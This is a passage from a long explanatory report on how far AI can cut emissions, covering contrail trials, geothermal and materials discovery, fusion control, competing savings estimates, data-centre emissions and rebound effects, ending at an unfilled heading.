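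The 62% figure has a different weakness, because the flights that followed the plan may have been easier cases. To check, Sankar and colleagues compared each of these flights with the normal route the software drew up for it. The expected contrail length still fell by 49%.

Two anonymous referees raised further doubts in the journal's public review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026). One called the estimates of avoided warming more or less random, because they used averages rather than the weather on the day. Sankar replied in July that the estimate is zero unless the satellite detected a contrail, so the day's weather does affect it. The researchers also added a second estimate, based on weather data for each contrail. For the flights that followed the plan, the original method gives 69% less warming and the new one 83%. The other referee stressed that the length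 of visible contrails is only a rough guide to their effect on the climate, and the satellite misses many of the narrow ones.

*Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026) reported in September 2026 that more than 80 Cathay Pacific flights had followed Google's advice and reduced contrail warming by an estimated 40%. Unlike the American Airlines crews in the earlier trial, the pilots could see the forecasts in the cockpit. But Google made the estimate itself, and its announcement mentions no control group, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier trial. A larger second phase is under way.

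Britain is trying a more direct approach. Over the next two winters, air traffic controllers over the north-east Atlantic will tell several hundred flights to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet, McDermott reports. The government is paying more than half of the £5 million cost. When controllers give the instruction, the approach doesn't depend on whether each airline's dispatchers are interested or have time. Controllers may find it harder to make room in crowded skies, which is partly why the tests are in winter, when there is less traffic.

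### From a forecast to tonnes avoided

The American Airlines trial published enough detail to follow the AI's output all the way to an effect on the climate.

| Step | What it needed | Flights left |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at least 10 tonnes of warming on the normal route | The AI model and ECMWF's forecast | 1,232 |
| Draw up an alternative route | Planning software that the airline already used | 1,232 |
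| Release the alternative plan | A dispatcher's decision | 190 |
| Fly it as planned | The crew, with clearance from air traffic control | 112 |
| Check for contrails | Satellite images and records of flight paths | 112 |

For every metre flown, contrails in the control group trapped about 9.2 million joules of heat, and those of the 112 flights about 2.8 million. The satellite covered roughly 4,500 km of each flight. Each of the 112 flights therefore avoided

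6.4 million × 4.5 million ≈ 29 trillion joules

The researchers count 3.36 trillion joules as equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, which gives 8.6 tonnes per flight and about 960 tonnes in all. Contrails affect temperature less than the heat they trap would suggest, so the 3.36 trillion includes a discount factor of 0.42. Sankar's reply to the referees implies that the published joules already included the same discount. If so, the researchers applied it twice, and applying it only once would raise the total to about 2,300 tonnes.

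Other corrections lower the estimate. Using the 49% reduction instead of 62% takes off about a fifth. Detours can also burn more fuel. The trial found no significant difference in fuel use, but its margin of error allows for an increase of up to 1.16%. If a flight burns 50 tonnes of fuel, that increase would add nearly 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per flight, or about 200 tonnes in all. A fair estimate for the trial is therefore between 550 and 2,300 tonnes.

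The trial required no new factory or permit, which makes this about the shortest route from an AI model to a climate benefit. Even so, 91% of the eligible flights dropped out because of decisions people made. If all 1,232 had flown their alternative plans with the same effect, the benefit would have been eleven times as large with no improvement in the AI. Google's Dinesh Sanekommu told Newsday that the next steps are to run a larger trial and build contrail forecasts into every provider's planning software.

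### Finding underground heat

Geothermal power plants use hot water or steam from underground to generate electricity at any hour. Developers have usually looked near hot springs and other signs at the surface, but many reservoirs have no such signs. In 2008 the US Geological Survey estimated that undiscovered reservoirs in the western United States could supply about 30 gigawatts, as much as 30 large nuclear reactors. Exploration is risky because a well can cost millions of dollars and turn out cold or dry.

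Zanskar, a start-up in Utah, uses narrow machine learning to improve the odds of finding hidden geothermal reservoirs. Its models learn from known geothermal sites which combinations of faults, rock types, gravity readings and other measurements tend to occur above hot water. They then score places where nobody has drilled. Geologists visit the most promising ones, take more measurements and drill test holes. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review reported in *How AI is uncovering hidden geothermal energy resources* that the company had confirmed a hidden reservoir in western Nevada, with porous rock at about 120°C roughly 800 metres down. Zanskar described it as the industry's first commercial discovery of this kind in more than 30 years.

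Drilling has confirmed the discovery, but one success doesn't show how much the AI improved the odds. Measuring that would require a list of all the sites the models recommended and a count of those that failed. Geologists in Nevada had already found hidden reservoirs by scoring maps with methods that relied more on expert judgement.

A reservoir also reduces emissions only once somebody builds a power plant on it. A 20-megawatt plant running 90% of the time would generate about 158,000 megawatt-hours a year. If this replaced gas-fired electricity, at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would avoid about 63,000 tonnes a year, at least 25 times the benefit of the whole contrail trial. But the developer must first lease the land, which in Nevada usually belongs to the federal government, pass environmental reviews, drill full-size wells, buy turbines and get a grid connection.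 AI shortens the search for a reservoir but leaves most of these steps unchanged.

### New materials and the dispute over them

The largest numbers in AI for climate come from materials science, and chemists disagree about how to interpret them. In November 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. They judged about 380,000 to be stable, which raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. The list included 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which could lead to better batteries.

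GNoME is a narrow model that predicts a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. The researchers generated candidates, for example by swapping one element for another in a known crystal, and kept those with a low predicted energy. They then calculated the energy more accurately with a slower physics simulation and trained GNoME on the results. They counted a crystal as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same elements had a lower energy. By the end, more than 80% of GNoME's proposed structures met this standard.

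The test is a computer calculation of a crystal's stability at absolute zero. It doesn't establish that anyone can make the crystal or that it would be useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that are impractical for batteries. However, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which shows that the predictions can be right but not that GNoME led anyone to make them.

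On the same day, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described a robotic laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted. Machine-learning models trained on published papers suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other models interpreted X-ray measurements of the product. When a recipe failed, the system proposed another. The team reported that the lab made 41 of the compounds in 17 days.

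Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the computer predictions put each metal in its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random, which is called disorder. The ordered and disordered versions can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern. The researchers think about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the data more carefully but maintained that the system had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do.

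The critics have the better case on novelty. The A-Lab's robots clearly did mix, heat and measure samples around the clock, which is useful in itself. But the lab also automated the interpretation of the measurements, and that was the step that went wrong. In terms of Wei's law, the A-Lab ran trials faster but checked the results less reliably.

A smaller project got closer to a working battery. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory started with 32 million possible solid electrolytes, the part of a battery that ions travel through. *Accelerating Computational Materials Discovery with Machine Learning and Cloud High-Performance Computing* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how narrow models and physics simulations reduced the list to 18 in about 80 hours of computing. Chemists then spent months making and testing some of the candidates, which replace part of the lithium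 with cheaper sodium. The material conducts ions, but a laboratory sample is still far from a battery that lasts a thousand charges and can be mass-produced at a competitive price.

AI work on carbon capture is still mostly in simulation. Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology ran about 38 million quantum-mechanical calculations on more than 8,400 porous materials that might absorb carbon dioxide from the air. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, which other researchers can use to train models that estimate in seconds how strongly a material holds carbon dioxide. Air usually contains far more water than carbon dioxide, and many materials absorb the water first, so the calculations include water. Engineers would still have to make a promising material by the tonne and run it through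 thousands of cycles.

### Controlling fusion plasma

A fusion power plant would release energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, without emitting carbon. In a tokamak, the most common design, magnetic fields hold a ring of gas, called plasma, at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma can change shape in milliseconds, so the magnets need constant adjustment. Engineers normally design a separate controller for each quantity they want to regulate, which takes a lot of work whenever they want a new plasma shape.

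*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how Degrave, Felici and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a single neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak. The network practised in a simulator, where it earned a higher reward the closer it kept the plasma to the desired shape and position. It then controlled all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas at once.

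Seo, Kim and colleagues tackled a more dangerous problem in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines in a plasma break and reconnect, which can end the reaction abruptly and damage the machine. The researchers trained a model on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to estimate the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. In new experiments on the same machine, a second network successfully adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep that risk low while maintaining high pressure.

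Both systems are narrow, and both have passed tests on real tokamaks. In October 2025, Google DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts that it hopes will produce more energy than its plasma absorbs. Better control could help, since an unstable plasma would make a power plant useless. But no fusion plant sells electricity yet, so AI control has not avoided any emissions so far. A commercial plant would also need materials that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to produce its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen.

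### Why some applications moved faster

AI made quick progress where a model had plenty of data or a good simulator and somebody was ready to use the result. ECMWF had decades of weather records, new weather each day to check its forecasts against, and its own forecasting service. The monsoon team also had more than a century of rainfall statistics and a ministry that could text tens of millions of people. In fusion, batteries and geothermal energy, the computing stage was also quick, but the experiments, drilling and construction that follow it are slower. Running GNoME for longer would add to a list of compounds that is already too long for chemists to work through.

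The pattern has exceptions. Zanskar found a reservoir despite having few known ones to learn from. The contrail forecast had a satellite archive, a willing airline and nothing to build, yet most of its plans went unused because dispatchers on busy nights were less willing than the airline to use them. Climate projection has data, simulators and cities eager for answers, but progress remains slow because nobody can check the results in time. At the A-Lab, robots removed much of the delay in testing, but identifying what they had made became the hard part.

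General AI models might change some of this. They have already translated an ocean model into modern code, and AlphaEvolve has improved a network for power-grid calculations, both tasks that a computer could check. They could also help with the slower stages by planning experiments, interpreting X-ray data more carefully or drafting permit applications. Most of these projects instead used AI to produce more candidates.

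## How much could AI cut emissions, and how much does it add?

By the best-known estimates, AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 1.4 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, which is more than data centres would add. Those cuts depend on people adopting AI widely and on it working as hoped. Nobody has measured savings on that scale, and even the well-documented contrail trial avoided at most about 2,300 tonnes. The estimates also leave out some ways AI can raise emissions, such as helping companies extract more oil and gas.

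### Stern's estimate for three sectors

The highest figure comes from *Green and intelligent*, a 2025 paper led by the economist Nicholas Stern, with Romani and other colleagues. It examines electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. It estimates that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035, and puts the emissions from powering data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e. One GtCO2e is the amount of greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

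| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (GtCO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get up to 20% more output from the same solar and wind equipment | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as the real thing | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | Increase car sharing and make electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Meat and dairy account for nearly all of the gap between the low and high totals. To estimate how far substitutes will spread, the researchers assume that sales follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They base the curve on the history of similar products. They rate the substitutes on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, using five colours from dark red to dark green, which gives 125 possible combinations. Each combination has a weighted score that corresponds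 to a point on the curve.

Without AI, this method projects that substitutes will have 8 to 14% of the market in 2035. The researchers then improve the ratings to represent AI's help. If AI finds proteins with a better taste and texture, the share rises to 18 to 33%. If it also makes substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every category, the share reaches 27 to 50%.

Going from 14% to 50% saves 3.0 GtCO2e, or about 0.083 GtCO2e per percentage point. Each point saves almost 1% of the 8.7 GtCO2e that meat and dairy produced in 2023. The calculation therefore seems to treat substitutes as nearly free of emissions, unless it assumes the sector will grow a lot by 2035.

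The main weakness is the step where the researchers improve the ratings. They calculate what would happen if AI made substitutes delicious and cheap, but don't estimate how likely that is. A model might propose thousands of promising proteins, but companies would still have to manufacture them and persuade cheese eaters to buy the products.

The electricity figure also seems high. Better forecasts can help a grid use power that it would otherwise waste, but they can't increase the sunlight that reaches a solar panel. Electricity accounts for more than half of the low total. If AI raised output by 10% instead of 20%, and the electricity saving shrank in proportion, the low total would fall from 3.2 to 2.3 GtCO2e.

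Stern and colleagues say they leave out AI's effect on high-emitting industries. They also leave out other sectors where AI might save energy and any help it gives to investors or policymakers, so their total could be too low as well as too high.

Six of the paper's eight authors have posts at Systemiq, a consultancy. The other two work at the London School of Economics (LSE), where one of the six also has a post. The paper criticises earlier estimates by Google and Microsoft, each made with a consultancy, partly because they did not fully disclose their methods. But the paper's own data, which Systemiq holds, is not public either, for what the paper calls "reasons of sensitivity". In an LSE press release, Stern warned that without public policy, companies may have only weak commercial incentives to use AI in these ways.

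### The International Energy Agency's estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that widespread adoption of existing uses of AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that this is about 5% of energy-related emissions. IEA's *AI and climate change* gives examples such as better routes and driving, which save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's energy, and better control of heating and cooling, which saves about 10% in a building.

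This is less than half of Stern's low figure, partly because the IEA excludes breakthroughs and food. Without meat and dairy, Stern's estimate would be 2.3 to 2.4 GtCO2e. The IEA is also blunter about the chances of success, saying that there is "currently no momentum" towards widespread adoption and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035.

The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, measures savings in energy this time. It estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers and businesses use, again if people overcome the barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Data is another barrier, since policies that make electricity data openly available cover only 10% of the world's consumption.

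### Where the 5 to 10% figure came from

In late 2023 Google began claiming that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and newspapers and academic papers repeated the claim. Briefly's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet*, which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the figure through a paper Google had written with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to a 2021 BCG analysis. BCG had extrapolated the figure from its "experience with clients".

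BCG's general impression of those clients is not useful evidence, though ten years of measurements from them might have been. Companies that pay consultants to help cut emissions probably have more room for cuts than most companies, or try harder to find them. In April 2025, Google was still using the figure in policy recommendations for the European Union.

Stern and colleagues convert the claim to 2.6–5.3 GtCO2e, which is close to their own range. The similarity doesn't confirm either estimate, because the two use different dates and methods and neither group has measured the savings.

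### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi then checked the evidence for such claims more widely. *The AI climate hoax*, Joshi's February 2026 report, argues that companies use the achievements of older, smaller AI systems to excuse the pollution from newer ones. Several environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth, commissioned and published the report shortly before an AI summit in New Delhi (Friends of the Earth, 2026).

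For the full report, published by Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), Joshi selected eight prominent sources and recorded each claim that a use of AI would reduce emissions. He noted what type of AI each claim involved and the strongest evidence it cited. Of the 154 claims, 26% cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited nothing. Most of the rest relied on news media, campaign groups, governments or unpublished papers.

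Joshi classed 150 of the claims as traditional AI, by which he mostly means narrow machine learning. Only four concerned consumer chatbots and similar tools, all from a 2023 Microsoft document. One of these said only that a programming assistant helped people write code faster. He found no example of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a substantial, verified cut in emissions.

The 97% figure depends somewhat on his choices. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft, and two were chapters of the same IEA report. He counted a chatbot trained only on climate science reports as traditional AI because its purpose is narrow. He also put 17 unclear cases in that category because none involved consumer tools. Different choices could change the percentage, but a list of uses such as weather forecasting and factory controls would still provide little evidence that chatbots cut emissions.

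Joshi acknowledges that he did not test the mathematical models behind the large totals, but he thinks his findings cast doubt on them because many rely on the same examples. His suspicion is reasonable, though a claim without a citation may still be true. He also misstates one of the totals, describing Stern's result as a 36% cut in global emissions. The 36% is the share of the gap between business as usual and an ambitious climate path that AI would close in the three sectors.

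Joshi is more convincing on individual claims. The IEA cited an estimate that AI could prevent up to half of the waste in construction materials, and he traced it to a cost-estimating company's website, which gave no evidence. Google said its tool for mapping sunny roofs would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That figure covered all the emissions the solar panels avoided, including those from panels that people would have installed without the tool.

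There is now better evidence for at least one narrow use. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to spot methane leaks from oil and gas sites in satellite data, then alerts companies and governments. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that the resulting repairs and other measures had the same benefit as eliminating a year's emissions from almost 24 million petrol cars. At 4 to 5 tonnes per car, that is roughly 100 million tonnes, far more than any project in the previous section has saved. But the UN is assessing its own programme, and some operators might have found their leaks without it.

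### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Consumption at those built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The IEA's April update projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook projected 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

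In 2025, the IEA estimated that powering data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers everything data centres do, including email and video streaming. In its April update, the IEA expects the figure to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

The emissions AI adds depend largely on what supplies the extra power. In 2025 the IEA expected renewables, combined with batteries, to meet half of the additional demand worldwide, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. The United States relies more on gas. Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists found fossil fuels would meet most of the projected demand from AI there under current policies.

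Some American data center developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, attributes the size of the increase to inefficient generators and leaking methane. He cites an estimate that 50 gigawatts of such plants would emit the equivalent of 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 18 months, or about 5 million tonnes per gigawatt each year. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, which at that rate would emit 76 to 137 million tonnes a year. Actual emissions should be lower, because on-site plants need spare capacity and would not all run at once.

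Other projections are much higher. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, warns that the data centres now planned in the United States could add as much as 662 million tons of emissions a year, nearly twice what the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. Wittenberg (2026), in *US data center power plants’ emissions could rival Australia’s, report says*, describes a similar projection that covers only announced projects with their own gas plants.

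Developers probably won't build everything they have announced. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have begun clearing land or building, and the waiting list for gas turbines stretches to 2032 (Udinmwen, 2026, *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*). But the gas plants that do get built will last. Microsoft has signed a 20-year agreement with Chevron for gas power in Texas, one of several such plans (Atkin, 2026, *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought*).

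### Why subtracting one total from the other can mislead

Stern and the IEA both compare the emissions AI might save with those data centres will produce. Even if the savings are larger, they justify the data centres' emissions only if they depend on building the data centres.

David Rolnick, a co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI, complained about the sales pitch that AI makes up for its energy use by helping the climate. He pointed out that the AI systems that help have little in common with energy-intensive language models like ChatGPT. "We can have the former without the latter," he wrote in a post that Beyond Fossil Fuels quotes. Its report also cites projections by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI, which writes text and makes images, uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030.

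Suppose narrow models cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes a year, and data centres emit 350 million tonnes, a tenth of it from running those models. The net saving is 1,050 million tonnes. If companies ran only the narrow models, the net saving would rise to 1,365 million. The other 315 million tonnes come from uses that may be valuable, such as medical advice or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but don't contribute to the climate savings.

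General and narrow AI models often share chips and buildings, and a general model can improve a narrow one, as AlphaEvolve did for power-grid calculations. General models might also make discoveries that narrow ones can't. That would be a good reason to use them on climate problems, but it is still a hope, and the savings from a narrow tool such as a leak detector shouldn't be credited to ChatGPT. Redirecting a lab's computers from mathematics to battery research would not reduce their electricity use, so the research would have to cut emissions enough to justify it.

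### Rebound effects

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this extra consumption the rebound effect. If better routes cut a car's fuel use by 10% per kilometre, and cheaper driving leads people to drive 3% further, total fuel use falls to 0.90 × 1.03 = 92.7% of the original. The saving is 7.3% instead of 10%, so the rebound cancels 27% of the expected saving.

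Larger rebounds are possible. The IEA warns that driverless cars could draw people away from public transport, which might wipe out the savings from AI. Stern and colleagues count 0.4 GtCO2e of savings from shared and better-used cars but leave out this effect. They point out that rebounds can also help the climate, for example if energy saved elsewhere were used to run carbon capture. But someone would have to pay for the carbon capture, whereas people would take cheap taxis without any added incentive.

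AI's electricity use is rising even as AI becomes more efficient, because demand is growing faster. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, because many more people used AI and some began using it for video, long reasoning and agents. Those tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Some of this growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, so it isn't all due to the rebound effect.

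AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add 1 to 4% to global energy demand in 2035. AI could also save about 3%, so the net effect could range from a 2% fall in energy use to a 1% rise. The effect on emissions would depend on how clean the extra energy was, and the IEA thinks energy policy and technology will matter much more than AI-driven growth.

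### AI in oil and gas extraction

Oil and gas companies use AI to find new deposits and recover more from existing ones. Hofmann (2026) gives examples in *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*. When extraction becomes cheaper, fuel prices tend to fall and people burn more. Campaigners call the resulting emissions "enabled emissions", a term that Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* explains.

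When one field produces an extra barrel of oil, the world burns less than one extra barrel, because lower prices lead some other producers to cut back. If AI helped a company produce 100 more barrels and its competitors cut back by 60, the world would burn 40 more. Any estimate of enabled emissions has to allow for this.

A study published in August 2026, in the same journal as Stern's, tried to measure the overall effect. It compared AI's benefits for fossil fuel producers with its benefits for renewable energy in 64 scenarios. The gains in fossil fuel production raised global emissions by roughly 1 to 5%. Total emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did little to raise fossil fuel productivity. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) describes the study as among the first to estimate this effect.

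Two of its four authors, Will and Holly Alpine, used to work at Microsoft and now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, Common Dreams reports. The other two are a Purdue University professor and an independent researcher. The paper's 5% figure, like Stern's 5.4 GtCO2e, depends heavily on assumptions about how much AI will improve each industry, so it deserves the same caution. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because an oil company that uses AI to lower its costs keeps the profit, while a company that uses AI to cut emissions may gain nothing unless a government rewards it.

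### How far adoption can fall short

AI stops being a net benefit to the climate when the savings people achieve with it fall below the emissions it adds. The share of potential savings needed to break even is the added emissions divided by the savings that full adoption would bring.

| Source of the savings estimate | Possible savings (million tonnes a year) | Data-centre emissions (million tonnes a year) | Share of the savings needed to break even |
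|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, best case | 5,400 | 400 | 7% |
| Stern and colleagues, worst case | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% |
| IEA, with its own projection | 1,400 | 350 | 25% |
| IEA, with Nelder's figure for planned US data centres | 1,400 | 662 | 47% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since it is based on existing technology and does not assume that developers build every planned data centre. It slightly overstates AI's emissions, because it includes those from email and streaming. Counting only the growth from today's 180 million tonnes lowers the share needed to about 12%.

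Rebound effects and extra oil push the share up again:

share needed = (data-centre emissions + extra fossil fuel emissions) / (possible savings × (1 − rebound))

With the IEA's figures and the 27% rebound from the driving example, people would have to achieve 350 / (1,400 × 0.73) = 34% of the possible savings for AI to break even. Fuel combustion emits about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If AI in oil and gas raised that by 1%, or 350 million tonnes, the share needed would double to 68%. Even if there were no rebound and everyone adopted every measure on the IEA's list, a 3% rise would cancel the net benefit.

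There is little data on how much of the potential people achieve in practice. In the contrail trial, only 9% of eligible flights followed the plan AI had helped draw up, although the airline had just started using it and the changes were voluntary. Automatic heating controls in buildings should do better because nobody has to approve each adjustment, but they must first be installed, and many buildings lack the digital equipment they need.

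## How far can technology solve a political problem?

Technology can settle a political problem when it makes the better option so cheap that few people still gain by opposing it. Chemists helped do this for the ozone layer, and cheap solar panels have partly done it for electricity. But most of the emission cuts due this decade depend on equipment that companies already sell. Prices, rules and local opposition slow its adoption, and a new invention mainly lowers prices.

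### How much of the problem is missing technology?

In 2022 IPCC Working Group 3, the part of the UN's climate panel that studies how to cut emissions, found that measures costing $100 or less per tonne could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. Together the measures could save 32 to 44 GtCO2e a year, and the world emitted about 59 GtCO2e in 2019. More than half of the potential costs less than $20 a tonne. Even if every measure in that cheaper half cost the full $20 and the rest cost $100, saving 30 billion tonnes a year would cost

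15 billion × $20 + 15 billion × $100 = $1.8 trillion

which is less than 2% of the world's annual output. These costs don't include the trouble of getting people to agree, such as an argument with neighbours over a wind farm. Governments have taken up only part of the offer, and 2030 is now too close for the rest.

Reaching net zero by 2050 requires more invention. According to Axios' *IEA: Path to net-zero emissions by 2050* (2021), the IEA expected existing technology to deliver most of the cuts needed by 2030, but almost half of those in 2050 to come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstration projects in 2021. The IEA's 2023 update lowered that share to about 35%. AI that is good at inventing could therefore matter a great deal for steel, cement and aviation in the 2040s.

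Inventions also need buyers. Of the 640 energy technologies the IEA tracks, about 115 are on sale but hardly used, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Almost 80 of those were on sale more than five years ago. Since 2020, about 40% of the designs still in development have moved up at least one step on the IEA's maturity scale, compared with 20% of those that had already reached the market. Around half of the little-used technologies involve hydrogen, carbon capture, or efficiency and electric equipment in buildings.

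The count is a poor guide to tonnes of emissions, because a minor component and a whole new way of making steel can each be one entry. The IEA also accepts that some products should fail because better ones have overtaken them. But engineers learn to make a product cheaply mainly by making and selling a lot of it, so a product without customers stays expensive. In buildings, when a landlord pays for insulation, the tenant often gets the lower bill, and a better insulating material would not resolve that conflict.

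### Permits, queues and changes of government

A new power plant needs permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that nearly 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a connection in the United States at the end of 2023, about twice the capacity of all existing U.S. power plants. Only 14% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. The typical project completed in 2023 had applied nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. The queue overstates how many projects developers intend to build, because they often apply for several sites and build on the cheapest.

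Suppose panels account for a third of the cost of a solar farm, and an AI finds a way to halve their price. The farm becomes a sixth cheaper, but the developer still waits five years to connect it to the grid. AI might shorten that wait by helping engineers calculate how each new plant would affect the grid. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, began working with Google to speed up its handling of connection applications. The calculation can show that a new line is necessary, but people still have to agree on who pays for it and whose land it crosses.

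Regulators have good reason to be cautious, because they take the blame for blackouts. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) describes several proven technologies that would make grids more resilient, but warns that these technologies will not reach their potential unless governments change rules that discourage their use. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies and other organisations, also named permits and connections as barriers in September 2026.

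Governments also change their policies. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewable power in 2030 by 5% because of changes in policy and regulation, and the US federal budget for energy research fell by 8%. Australia brought in a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Some of the opposition that politicians fear may not exist. *Politicians vastly overestimate opposition to climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes a study in which British members of parliament persistently misjudged public opinion on climate policy, which may be holding back new laws.

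The world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*, but energy-related emissions still rose slightly. Electricity demand grew by about 3%, and renewables and nuclear power met nearly 60% of the increase. Fossil fuels met most of the remainder, so the new clean power added to the world's energy supply but did not yet replace existing sources.

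### Weinberg's technological fix and its critics

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought technology could sometimes remove a social problem without first changing people's behaviour or institutions. He called this a technological fix in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). One of his examples was water shortages, which a government could address by building nuclear plants that take the salt out of seawater, instead of trying to persuade millions of people to use less water. A more disturbing example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with keeping the peace without any improvement in human nature.

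Weinberg's claim was fairly modest. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* explains that he wanted quick fixes for the most urgent problems, at least to relieve pain while people worked out more complete solutions. A flood forecast is a good fix in this sense because it gives people time to leave, even though it does nothing about the warming.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, explained why such fixes often disappoint. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they contrasted the "wicked problems" of public policy with the "tame" ones of science and engineering. Their examples of tame problems were solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves, all of which resemble problems where AI has succeeded. Each can be stated clearly, and people can tell when it has been solved.

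A wicked problem has no agreed definition and no clear test of whether it has been solved. People who blame climate change on oil companies, on wealthy consumers or on the price of clean energy are describing different problems, and each description implies a remedy. Policies can be better or worse but never simply correct, and nobody can try one on a country and then restore the country to its earlier state. Rittel and Webber's account fits climate politics well, but it is less useful as a label for the whole climate problem because some parts, such as the chemistry of cement, are tame problems, which can be clearly defined and whose solutions can be tested.

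In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked "solutionism", the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. One of his examples was BinCam, a kitchen bin that photographed people's rubbish and posted the pictures on Facebook so that users could compete to recycle more. Morozov worried that even if BinCam worked, people who recycled to win a game might stop thinking of recycling as something they owe to others. His objection is weaker for power stations, since few people want to think about their duties each time they turn on a light.

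### The three rules

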